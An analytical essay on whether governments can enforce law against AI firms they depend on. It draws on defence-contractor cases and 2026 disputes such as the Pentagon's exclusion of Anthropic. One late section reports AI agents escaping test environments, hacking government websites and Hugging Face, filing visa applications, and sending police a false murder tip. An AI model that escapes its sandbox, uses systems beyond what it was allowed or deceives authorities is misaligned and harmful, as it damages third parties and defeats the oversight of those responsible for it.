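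Whether a state can enforce the law against AI firms depends largely on who owns the AI. An oil state usually owns its oil, so its rulers don't answer to a company, and it is the citizens who lose out. If private companies keep the AI, the state could come to depend on them while also needing its people less. Oil exporters ended their dependence on private companies by taking over the companies' assets, but an AI developer's most valuable assets are also its easiest to move.

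### When the state becomes a shareholder

Governments can buy part of an industry to share in its profits without seizing it. The US federal government has acquired stakes in 41 companies during Donald Trump's second term, according to the Cato Institute, a free-market research group cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In an October 2026 report carried by Mint, the Wall Street Journal counted 43 deals and put total spending at around $30 billion.

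The largest of these investments is in Intel, the chipmaker. In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for just under 10% of the company. The stake's value peaked at $61 billion, then fell by about $20 billion in a few weeks. Under the agreement, the government has no seat on Intel's board and votes with the board on most matters, so it loses money when Intel does badly but has little control over the company. The Commerce Department, which arranged the investment, also decides which chips American companies may export, so its rulings can affect the price of the government's shares.

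US Steel gave the government a "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. Such a veto gives a state control without tying its finances to the company's share price. A government that wants to be able to punish an AI company would do better with a golden share than with 10% of the stock.

OpenAI's proposal to share its equity with the public is closer to the Intel model. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* that the government would get 5% of the shares, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. Other developers might have to do the same, and Congress might have to approve. It was unclear whether officials would also ask for a veto. If a suspension cut OpenAI's value by 30%, the government would lose about $13 billion on paper. The government could absorb that loss, but whoever ordered the suspension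 would get bad press.

OpenAI has also suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and could pay the returns directly to citizens. Spreading the money would help, since a penalty against one company would barely reduce the fund's value. Norway's oil fund invests only abroad, so it owns no companies that Norwegian authorities would normally have to discipline. The payments to citizens could be a problem, however, because voters who receive an annual cheque from the AI industry may not want a regulator to act against it.

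In October 2026 Anthropic promised 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The fund would be part of the company, Boston 25 News reports, and Anthropic has yet to explain who would benefit or how it would run the fund. Unlike under state ownership, the treasury would hold no shares and so would lose nothing if a regulator punished Anthropic, though charities that came to rely on the fund might object to the punishment.

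By early December 2026 Trump was reportedly considering a government stake in Nvidia. The White House had just helped to reinstate the company's chief executive. Trump had told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as insider trading. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a stake in the teams, because it might favour the companies it owns shares in over their competitors. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, want to know what stops the government's shareholdings from influencing permits and other regulatory decisions, and DeHaven expects them to investigate in 2027.

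States have punished companies they own. In 2004 Norwegian prosecutors fined the oil company Statoil over payments meant to influence officials in Iran, although the Norwegian state held more than 70% of its shares. The chairman and the chief executive had already resigned. But the fine was only 20 million kroner, about $3 million at the time, and Statoil did not have to shut down any rigs.

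## Do governments punish suppliers they cannot replace?

Fining Statoil did not interrupt any service that Norwegian ministries used. A government that excludes one of its own suppliers faces a harder choice, because it must then get the same service from someone else. Armies and tax offices have relied on hard-to-replace contractors for decades, and researchers have studied what happens when those contractors commit fraud.

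### How an office becomes locked in

The benefits office in the earlier example needed a year to change AI suppliers. Its dependence might have started with a cheap introductory offer. When a model costs a dollar, an agency has little reason to compare suppliers or ask what leaving would cost. In 2021, after a series of hacks, Microsoft offered federal agencies free security upgrades for a limited period. ProPublica reported in 2024 that people involved in the plan had expected agencies to keep the upgraded products and pay for them later. Microsoft said it had only wanted to respond to an urgent government request.

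Switching suppliers then becomes harder as staff build their work around the product. They learn which claims the model tends to misread. Programmers connect it to the payment system and write instructions that may suit only this model, while records accumulate in the supplier's format. Licence terms can make leaving even more expensive. Since 2019 Microsoft has charged customers more to run some of its software on certain rival clouds than on its own. Britain's competition authority concluded in 2025 that this harmed competition, and found that fewer than 1% of customers changed cloud provider in a year.

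A new supplier may also need a security certificate before it can handle government records. Certification keeps out unsafe products, but it also protects whichever supplier already has it. Suppose the office needs three months to choose a replacement, nine for certification, four to convert its records and two to retrain staff. It can convert the records during certification, so the move takes 14 months. Hiring more programmers would not shorten the move, because the conversion would already be finished before certification ends.

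Lock-in also lets a supplier charge more than its rivals. If switching costs $6 million and the new contract would run for three years, the office saves money by staying as long as its current supplier charges less than $2 million a year above the rival's price.

### What exclusion stops

The Pentagon used a national security power against Anthropic that is separate from ordinary suspension and debarment. Those depend on whether a contractor is "presently responsible", meaning whether the government can trust it with a contract today. A company that committed fraud two years ago may pass if it has since repaid the money, dismissed the people involved and improved its controls. A large company can do all this fairly quickly, but a small firm can hardly dismiss an owner who committed the fraud. The test therefore favours large contractors even when the government could easily replace them.

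A suspension requires "adequate evidence" of misconduct and often lasts a year or less, while a debarment often follows a conviction and generally lasts no more than three years, according to *Fraud in the DoD*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by two Air Force investigators (McLaughlin and Rowe, 2019). Under federal purchasing rules, agencies may let existing contracts run unless the agency head decides otherwise, although McLaughlin and Rowe write that debarment affects current contracts. Agencies need a compelling reason to extend those contracts or sign new ones with the excluded firm. The Pentagon's rules list the lack of any other supplier as one such reason, so the Pentagon can continue to buy from a firm it cannot replace.

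If the benefits office's contract has 18 months left and the government suspends the supplier for 12, the office keeps its service and the supplier loses only the new business it would have won that year. A three-year debarment would force the office to switch suppliers, but switching takes 14 months, so the office could finish before the contract ends. Exclusion is therefore easier to threaten than an immediate shutdown, although it also hurts the supplier less.

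Suspension or debarment can do a supplier very little harm. In 1985 the US government suspended General Dynamics, which built submarines and fighter aircraft, then gave it new contracts worth $892.2 million on the day it lifted the suspension. In 1989 the government debarred Boeing's Washington office for mishandling Pentagon planning documents, but McLaughlin and Rowe point out that the office sold no goods or services to the government.

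### What happens to contractors accused of fraud

The best-known evidence that important contractors are punished lightly comes from the stock market. *Defense procurement fraud, penalties, and contractor influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) measured companies' abnormal returns when newspapers reported investigations, indictments or suspensions. An abnormal return is the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain. If a share that normally tracks the market falls by 2% on a day when the market rises by 1%, its abnormal return is −3%. The sample covered 98 companies and 249 alleged frauds between 1983 and 1995.

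Companies outside the top 100 defence contractors lost market value and later government revenue, while those in the top 100 lost almost none of either. The gap remained after adjusting for company size, type of fraud and previous offences, so it probably isn't because the top 100 committed lesser offences.

Dependence might explain this, but the economists measured a company's rank, which can reflect other things. The hundredth-largest contractor may sell something that ten others make. Top contractors also have better lobbyists and more practice at bargaining with prosecutors. According to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, when the aircraft maker Northrop pleaded guilty in one case, prosecutors in California agreed to drop other investigations, and both sides promised not to publicise this. A better test would compare top contractors that have no rival with those that have several.

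A newer study, *Fraud Allegations and Government Contracting* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), finds that agencies do react to fraud, but late and moderately. The two economists used 296 lawsuits that whistleblowers brought between 2000 and 2012 under the False Claims Act, which lets them sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Because the lawsuits began at different times, the economists could compare changes in an accused firm's contracts with changes at other firms over the same period. They followed the contracts for four years around each filing.

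Agencies did not reduce their total spending with accused firms, but they replaced about 14% of cost-plus contracts with fixed-price ones. A cost-plus contract pays the contractor's reported costs plus a profit margin, so a fixed price makes it harder to profit from an inflated bill. After an investigation ended in a settlement, spending fell by about 15%. For a firm with $200 million of contracts, half of them cost-plus, about $14 million would move to fixed prices after the allegation, and the total would fall to about $170 million after the settlement.

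The government's initial patience is defensible, since it ends up declining to pursue most of these allegations. The later cut shows that agencies can often do without some of what an offender sells. But they kept buying the other 85%, and an average over hundreds of cases may include firms that lost no sales because nobody could replace them.

*Unraveling the Impact of Distributed Government Authority* (Abdurakhmonov, Yu and Shi, 2026) compared defence contracts with inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a separate agency that should care less than the Pentagon about whether missiles arrive on time. Contractors on fixed prices faced less oversight, and those on cost-plus contracts faced more. The paper suggests that inspectors worry less about fixed-price contractors because the Pentagon vets them thoroughly beforehand. This is leniency towards a type of contract,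 which a firm can hold whether or not it has rivals. If both studies are right, though, an agency that moves a suspected fraudster to fixed prices may also be sparing it some safety inspections.

McLaughlin and Rowe asked whether fines stop contractors from committing fraud. They collected 511 cases from 1995 to 2018 involving 96 contractors and $13.5 billion in fines. They then used 1,021 yearly observations of individual firms from 2012 to 2017 to estimate an equation whose main terms are

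$$\text{Fraud}_{i,t} = \alpha + \beta_1\,\text{Fines}_{i,t} + \beta_2\,\text{Size}_{i,t} + \beta_3\,\text{GovSales}_{i,t} + \dots$$

The paper's model of whether a firm committed fraud in a given year includes the firm's sales to the government. In the preferred version, each extra dollar of fines lowers the probability of fraud by 0.000000000732. The paper calls this effect negligible and concludes that fines do not deter fraud.

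But one dollar is a tiny fine. On the same estimate, a $100 million fine would lower the probability of fraud by about 7 percentage points, which is a substantial effect. The estimate is also very uncertain, and the true effect of such a fine could plausibly be anything from a 21-point fall to a 6-point rise. The fraud variable may also be coded backwards, which would reverse the result. Firms committed fraud in 213 of the 1,021 observations, or 21%, but the thesis gives the variable's average as 78%, which is close to the share of observations without fraud. The study is weak evidence about deterrence, and it doesn't test whether officials are lenient to firms they need.

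According to the paper's raw figures, the ten largest defence contractors paid $7.4 billion in penalties over about 24 years, or roughly $310 million a year, and won $155 billion in contracts in 2018 alone. Average yearly penalties were about 0.2% of the value of the 2018 contracts. The fair comparison would be with what the companies gained from the frauds, but nobody knows that amount.

Officials are also lenient with suppliers they could replace. The defence company L-3 admitted in 2015 that it had known for years that its gun sights failed in cold or humid conditions and had not told the government. It paid $25.6 million, but officials neither charged it with a crime nor barred it from government contracts, according to *Drawing a Bead on Contractor Misconduct* by the watchdog group POGO. Other companies make gun sights, so dependence is a poor explanation for this leniency. POGO also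 found that only about 7% of the more than 2,100 resolved cases in its database of large contractors were criminal prosecutions.

Selling to the government can make companies more law-abiding. *Government Contracting and Wage Compliance* reports that firms underpay their workers less after they win government contracts, especially where the government can monitor them closely. A contractor that hopes for more orders has a reason to obey the law, provided it believes the government could buy from someone else.

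### SpaceX and the scorecards

In June 2025 the US government tried to find out how much of its business with Elon Musk's companies it could do without. Donald Trump and Musk had quarrelled over a budget bill, and Trump wrote that cancelling Musk's contracts would be the easiest way to save billions. Musk replied that his rocket company, SpaceX, would begin decommissioning the Dragon spacecraft, which takes NASA's astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

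On 9 June the General Services Administration asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for "scorecards" listing the value of each SpaceX contract and any competitors able to do the work. White House and Pentagon officials concluded that most of the contracts were critical, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and relayed in *Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut* (2025).

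SpaceX carried out 138 of the 145 American launches in 2024, according to Breaking Defense's *Amid Trump, Musk blowup, canceling SpaceX contracts could cripple DoD launch program*. That share overstates the Pentagon's dependence, because many of those rockets carried SpaceX's own satellites. The Space Force planned to divide its 54 most demanding military launches over the following years among three companies, with 28 going to SpaceX, 19 to United Launch Alliance and seven to Blue Origin.

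SpaceX had broken no rule in the quarrel. Trump wanted to punish its owner for criticising him, and the government's dependence on the company protected it from political revenge. The case still bears on enforcement, because an official with a strong legal reason to exclude SpaceX would have received the same scorecards.

Regulators had exercised some power over SpaceX. In July 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the company's main rocket, the Falcon 9, for about two weeks after one failed in flight. That September it proposed fining SpaceX $633,009 for allegedly breaching its launch licences. The grounding was a safety measure rather than a penalty, and the fines were tiny for a company of SpaceX's size.

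The Pentagon has since become more dependent on SpaceX. In February 2026 it stopped launching military satellites on ULA's new Vulcan rocket because of a fault in a booster. The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* reports that it later moved six Vulcan launches to SpaceX, and that ULA will get later ones in exchange. The Space Force could ground Vulcan because SpaceX was available to launch its satellites, but it would have had much more trouble grounding SpaceX.

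A ULA Vulcan rocket carrying 40 Amazon satellites failed on 15 November. Blue Origin, whose rocket exploded on its launchpad in May, hopes to fly again in January (Novelly, *ULA's Vulcan mishap underscores U.S. "launch crisis"*, 2026). SpaceX plans to use the Falcon 9 less and move to its much larger Starship, which many military satellites were not designed to fit, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026). Money alone will not produce another supplier soon, because established rocket makers have typically missed the target date for a new rocket's first launch by two to four years, according to a market research firm cited by Novelly.

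Dependence may also be costing the Pentagon money. A Reuters investigation, carried in Military Times as *Pentagon spars with SpaceX over Starlink price hike during Iran war* (2026), reported that during the war SpaceX asked for about $25,000 a month instead of $5,000 for each Starlink connection that guided attack drones, and that the Pentagon agreed to pay. The drones had cost about $30,000 each, and no other company offered a comparable network. Musk and a Pentagon spokesman both said the report was wrong, but neither said which part.

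### Fujitsu after the Post Office scandal

Between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, mostly of theft or false accounting. Much of the evidence consisted of cash shortfalls recorded by Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the Japanese company Fujitsu. In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could have caused the shortfalls. But the House of Commons Treasury Committee reported in 2024 that public bodies linked to the Treasury had given Fujitsu about £1.4 billion of contracts after that ruling.

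In January 2024, after a television drama made the scandal notorious, Fujitsu promised not to bid for government work until a public inquiry had finished. It made exceptions for existing customers and for cases where the government agreed it needed Fujitsu's skills. Fujitsu wrote these exceptions itself, but they resemble the American exceptions for compelling reasons. In 2025, it won a £125 million contract for Northern Ireland's land registry.

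Lock-in explains why the Post Office kept Horizon, which thousands of branches use every day. The Post Office tried to move the system from Fujitsu's data centres to Amazon's cloud but gave up in 2022. It then extended Fujitsu's contract until March 2026 while it looked for a replacement.

Dependence on Fujitsu doesn't explain the land registry contract, because other companies could have built the new system. Officials had other reasons to be cautious about rejecting Fujitsu. No court had convicted the company, the inquiry had not finished, and a bidder rejected without good legal grounds can sue. The government was also in an awkward position because it owned the Post Office, which had brought most of the prosecutions.

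Excluding Fujitsu would have done little for the victims, who had been convicted years earlier and needed money. Fujitsu said it had a moral obligation to contribute to their compensation, but by mid-2025 taxpayers had paid more than £1 billion and Fujitsu had not yet paid its share.

### Microsoft after the 2023 breach

In May 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to get into the email accounts of 22 organisations. They read the emails of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department. The department noticed the intrusion using detailed activity records that Microsoft charged extra for at the time.

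The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in April 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and that its security culture was inadequate. But the board could only make recommendations. Federal agencies kept buying from Microsoft, and in September 2025 the General Services Administration announced a wider deal, with discounts it valued at $3.1 billion in the first year. The deal let many agencies use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, free for up to 12 months. Excluding Microsoft in 2026 would therefore have meant replacing more than in 2023.

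Dependence may explain this, since many federal employees log in, write and send email with Microsoft's products. Google could take over the email, but moving the login systems would be much harder. The legal case for a penalty was also weak. Microsoft was itself the victim of a crime, and American law rarely makes software companies pay for poor security. An agency could have questioned whether Microsoft was presently responsible, but Microsoft would have pointed to its reforms, which included making more activity records free and tying part of its executives' pay to security. Public criticism seems to have led to some improvements without any penalty.

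### How the Air Force punished Boeing

The US government has excluded a major supplier of a vital service. While Boeing and Lockheed Martin were competing to launch military satellites in the late 1990s, Boeing employees obtained thousands of pages of Lockheed's confidential documents. In July 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing space units and took away seven of the company's launches, giving most of them to Lockheed. The Air Force estimated Boeing's loss at about $1 billion.

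During the 20-month suspension, the Air Force granted waivers for some launches it considered essential and kept buying aircraft from the rest of Boeing. The punishment was still substantial. In 2006 Boeing paid another $615 million to settle this case and a second procurement scandal, though the company itself faced no criminal charges.

The Air Force could do this because it had helped pay for two new rockets, Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed's Atlas V, partly so that it would never depend on one. Its decision also affected only the units that had cheated. But there were too few launches to keep two companies profitable. In December 2006, with the Pentagon's support, Boeing and Lockheed merged their launch businesses to form ULA. The military then had a single supplier for these launches until 2015, when the Air Force certified SpaceX.

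## What happened when the US government confronted AI firms in 2026?

When the Pentagon excluded Anthropic in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model it relied on for classified work. The Pentagon took seven months to move that work to other companies' models, and it used Claude in a war it fought during that time. By contrast, the Air Force was able to suspend Boeing in 2003 because Lockheed Martin had its own rocket.

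### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration now calls the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a special government usage policy. That September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it then dropped all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, a summary of the company's court petition.

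The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations its software may support. It had some practical reasons to worry. Anthropic builds its restrictions into the model, and they had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports from the later court opinion that the two sides had also argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

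Anthropic replied that no "intimidation or punishment" would change its mind about the two uses. It pointed out that it had supported the American military since June 2024 and wanted to continue. It argued that blacklisting the company would set a dangerous precedent for any American firm that negotiates with the government.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act that Claude posed a significant risk, that no milder measure was reasonably available, and that the matter was urgent. The 2018 law lets agencies exclude products they consider a danger to government computer systems. The National Law Review reports that the Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department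 180 days to remove all Anthropic products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

According to Anthropic, Hegseth had first implied that anyone who did business with the military would have to stop doing business with Anthropic. That could have threatened the company's survival, because the cloud firms that host Claude also sell to the Pentagon. The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that it applied only to customers' use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

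### Seven months to remove one model

The day after the February announcement, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Pentagon used Claude in the war, partly through Maven Smart System, a platform run by the defence contractor Palantir that analysts use to sort satellite images and drone footage. People familiar with the system told the BBC that Claude and other models then helped to identify possible targets, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. The Pentagon relied on Claude in combat for months after declaring that an urgent security interest required it to drop the model.

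Removing Claude was hard because other software depended on it. Parts of Maven ran on instructions and automated steps that developers had written with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir had to rebuild those parts as well as replace the model. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in a report carried by Air Force Times that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. Staff went back to Microsoft Excel for some searches of large datasets, and developers faced losing the agents (AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) they had built for such work. One official told Reuters in the same report that people complied because "no one wants to end their career over this".

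Some Pentagon employees replaced Claude as slowly as they could, and the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting a settlement before the deadline. Such delays can weaken the government's threat from within. If enough officials expect their superiors to back down, they won't prepare a substitute, and backing down will be the easiest choice left at the deadline.

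The Pentagon did not back down, though accounts of its progress conflict. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research and engineering, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had finished moving "months ago". The BBC's sources cast doubt on the claim about Maven. They said that the military was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and that Maven was one of the main ways it did so. Both accounts may be skewed, since Michael had a reason to make the change look easy and contractors who liked Claude had the opposite incentive.

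On 5 October the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports the same statement. The announcement came 216 days after Hegseth's determination and 36 days past the deadline, but far sooner than Saunders had estimated. His estimate may have been too high, or the Pentagon may have certified the substitutes faster than usual.

The new tools may also perform worse. A contractor told Reuters that Grok, xAI's model, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. But Michael says that soldiers using Maven liked recent versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Both claims are weak evidence without a test of the models on the same tasks.

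The government could exclude Anthropic because Google, OpenAI and xAI wanted the work. All three already had Pentagon agreements, and they won further contracts while Anthropic was in court. Officials who reviewed SpaceX's contracts in 2025 had found few alternatives to that company. Michael now says it was a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it, because the leading developer changes so often. Having models from several suppliers also makes it easier for the military to punish one of them, though Michael's reason has nothing to do with law enforcement.

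### What each side lost

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. The company took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, or about $184 million a day. The Pentagon therefore took away at most slightly more than one day's revenue. Revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter while the removal was under way.

The indirect losses may be larger. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its stock market prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and says customers may delay buying or demand extra protection in their contracts. Prospectuses list possible risks, so the warning doesn't prove that customers left. But according to the National Law Review, a contractor that uses the same accounting software for Pentagon and other work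 may not know whether the ban covers Claude in that software, and may drop Claude throughout the company to be safe.

The Pentagon's own losses were probably substantial, but nobody outside it can put a figure on them because the worst were in staff time. In the terms of the enforcement game, the government accepted a high disruption cost to impose a penalty that was small for this company. It carried out its threat in full, and Anthropic still kept both of its restrictions.

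Trump remained on good terms with the company's chief executive, Amodei, whom he called "great" and met twice at the White House in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had finished. An AI company can evidently lose one department as a customer and still have access to the president.

### Two laws and two verdicts

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under an older procurement law, which defines a supply chain risk more narrowly. Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts and got different results.

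| | Section 3252 (the older law) | Section 4713 (the 2018 law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Last item in the list of harmful acts | "otherwise subvert" a system | "otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
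| Ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that a company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary intent on sabotage. She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by retaliating against the company for its statements about AI.

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, did not dispute her reading of the older law. But the majority held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to do certain tasks, and that what matters under the 2018 law is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the opinion. The judges saw no retaliation, because the Pentagon had kept trying to buy from Anthropic despite the company's years of campaigning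 for AI safety. They concluded that the real cause was Anthropic's refusal to accept "all lawful uses".

Anthropic had argued that the label harmed it more than simply ending the contract would have, because it branded the company a threat to national security. The majority was sceptical, noting that investors reportedly valued the company at over $900 billion after the exclusion. It also accepted Hegseth's choice to cut ties at once rather than slowly review each system. In other cases, a court that insisted on such a review would give an indispensable firm months to negotiate.

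Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading would let the government exclude any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes, even lawful ones. The National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, an ordinary feature that the government could now treat as a supply chain risk.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing what the Pentagon wants (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed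 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

Whoever wins, the government excluded Anthropic before anyone had shown that it broke a law. Anthropic had refused terms that a customer wanted. The case is good evidence that a state can give up an AI supplier it is using, even in wartime, if it has other suppliers to turn to and is willing to wait. It is weaker evidence about ordinary enforcement, because ministers who feel that a company has publicly defied them may accept losses that they would not accept over a hidden safety test.

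The case may even have weakened deterrence, because Anthropic's rivals saw the government punish lawful conduct. They may conclude that pleasing officials is safer than following rules. A company that believes this would be easy for the Pentagon to deal with, but it might not take a regulator's safety requirements any more seriously.

### Eighteen days without two Claude models

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic did not apply to the company's private customers. On 12 June the US government went further and issued an export-control order on two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both down worldwide. The government lifted the order on 30 June.

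Export controls restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, and under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. A company that can't check every user's nationality may therefore have to turn everyone away, which could explain why Americans lost the models too.

The June order was the event of 2026 that most resembled the earlier example of a three-month suspension. The US government interrupted a product that customers at home and abroad were paying for, even though it was counting on AI companies for growth. The order is evidence against the view that a government can never do this to companies it depends on.

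Still, the shutdown lasted only 18 days, about a fifth as long as the suspension in the example. An office can let work pile up for that long and catch up later, or temporarily use another model. That is also too short for a customer to finish moving to another supplier, so we can infer little about how many would have left for good. Anthropic's revenue for April to June, $11.56 billion, doesn't resolve this either, because it covers ten ordinary weeks as well as the days of the shutdown.

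The order was an export control, which is meant to prevent harm rather than to punish in the usual sense. Officials can impose one without finding that a company broke any rule, which makes it quick to use and easy to withdraw. A company has much less to fear from an order it expects to last two or three weeks than from a suspension that lasts until the company has proved its model safe.

### When AI agents broke into other people's systems

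Over the summer and autumn, AI developers disclosed conduct that looked much more like lawbreaking than Anthropic's refusal had. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from test environments several times and hacked government websites and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. One of Anthropic's test models filed 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, 19 of them in August. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

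A person who did these things on purpose could expect prosecution. Responsibility is less clear when a model does them during a test. American law on computer break-ins generally requires that someone intended the unauthorised access, and the developers say they didn't. Prosecutors would therefore face a difficult case even against a company the government didn't depend on.

The administration first responded with an agreement. On 29 September, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House Accord on what he calls "super intelligence". The companies promised internal controls and teams to run them, outside auditors, and an independent committee to oversee the teams. *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, from the Czech news site iDNES.cz, reports that Trump described the accord as morally binding and stressed self-regulation. The accord is voluntary, so breaking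 a promise made in it is not in itself an offence.

The government's tone changed in October. Anthropic had discovered several incidents in late September, and on 8 October it told the State Department about the visa applications. The next day, the leaders of a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that immediately reporting such incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional" for companies. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point out that the statement did not make clear what would happen to companies that did not comply. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the statement a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

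The threat did not name a penalty, so a company can't weigh it and may guess too low. One advantage of the vagueness is that the government has not committed itself to a measure it would later be afraid to use. The force also has members with real powers. Its co-chairs include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Michael, who had just overseen the Pentagon's break with Anthropic.

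Ferguson's commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had already begun to investigate. On 30 September it confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026). Two weeks later it demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It also plans to question their top executives, Engadget reports, citing an unnamed source quoted by Axios.

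The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It obtains an order that forbids the practice and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. A first case against OpenAI or Anthropic would probably end in new obligations, perhaps including an outside assessor, and would not interrupt the company's services. The government could therefore carry out a threat to bring such a case without losing services it depends on.

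State governments can act against AI firms without waiting for the federal government. In mid-October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had violated consumer protection laws. A state that buys little from OpenAI and collects no tax from OpenAI's staff would bear hardly any of the disruption caused by a penalty, so it has less reason than the federal government to hold back.

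The Justice Department, by contrast, is centralizing control. In November it announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), prosecutors may have to notify the task force when they want to open an investigation, and again before they bring charges or settle. Better coordination could help prosecutors who know little about AI, but the task force is also supposed to protect America's lead in the technology. A local prosecutor might have charged a company without considering the national economy, but officials in Washington will now have a chance to consider it first. Similar internal concerns about the economy stopped the prosecution of HSBC.

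Trump maintains that nobody can slow AI down. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that he considers AI vital to the national interest and has resisted calls to slow it. In a poll that CBS cites, however, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten considered it very or extremely important that the government keep it under human control. A president can refuse to slow the industry and still punish one company for a break-in, but a company that hears him say AI must not slow down may doubt that he would suspend its best model.

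On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord and set dates. By the end of 2026 each company is to form a team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then. The summary of the White House statement in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* includes no penalty for missing a date.

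No federal agency appears to have fined or charged a company over the intrusions by then. The government's dependence on AI firms could explain this, but so could the president's enthusiasm for the industry or the difficulty of proving intent. It was also still early, since the FTC had sent its demands only seven weeks before and investigations of large companies commonly take more than a year.

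## Can countries without leading AI firms enforce their rules?

Unlike American regulators, regulators in Brussels and Canberra who investigate OpenAI have to fear that a more powerful government will take the company's side. A country that buys its AI from the United States depends on both the company that runs the model, which can cut off the service, and the US government, which can forbid the company to serve foreigners. Punishing the company may also provoke the US government.

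Few countries can avoid depending on foreign AI firms. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) of the University of Surrey report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind the most capable models. They see no other state on a credible path to building such models independently.

### What foreign customers lost in June 2026

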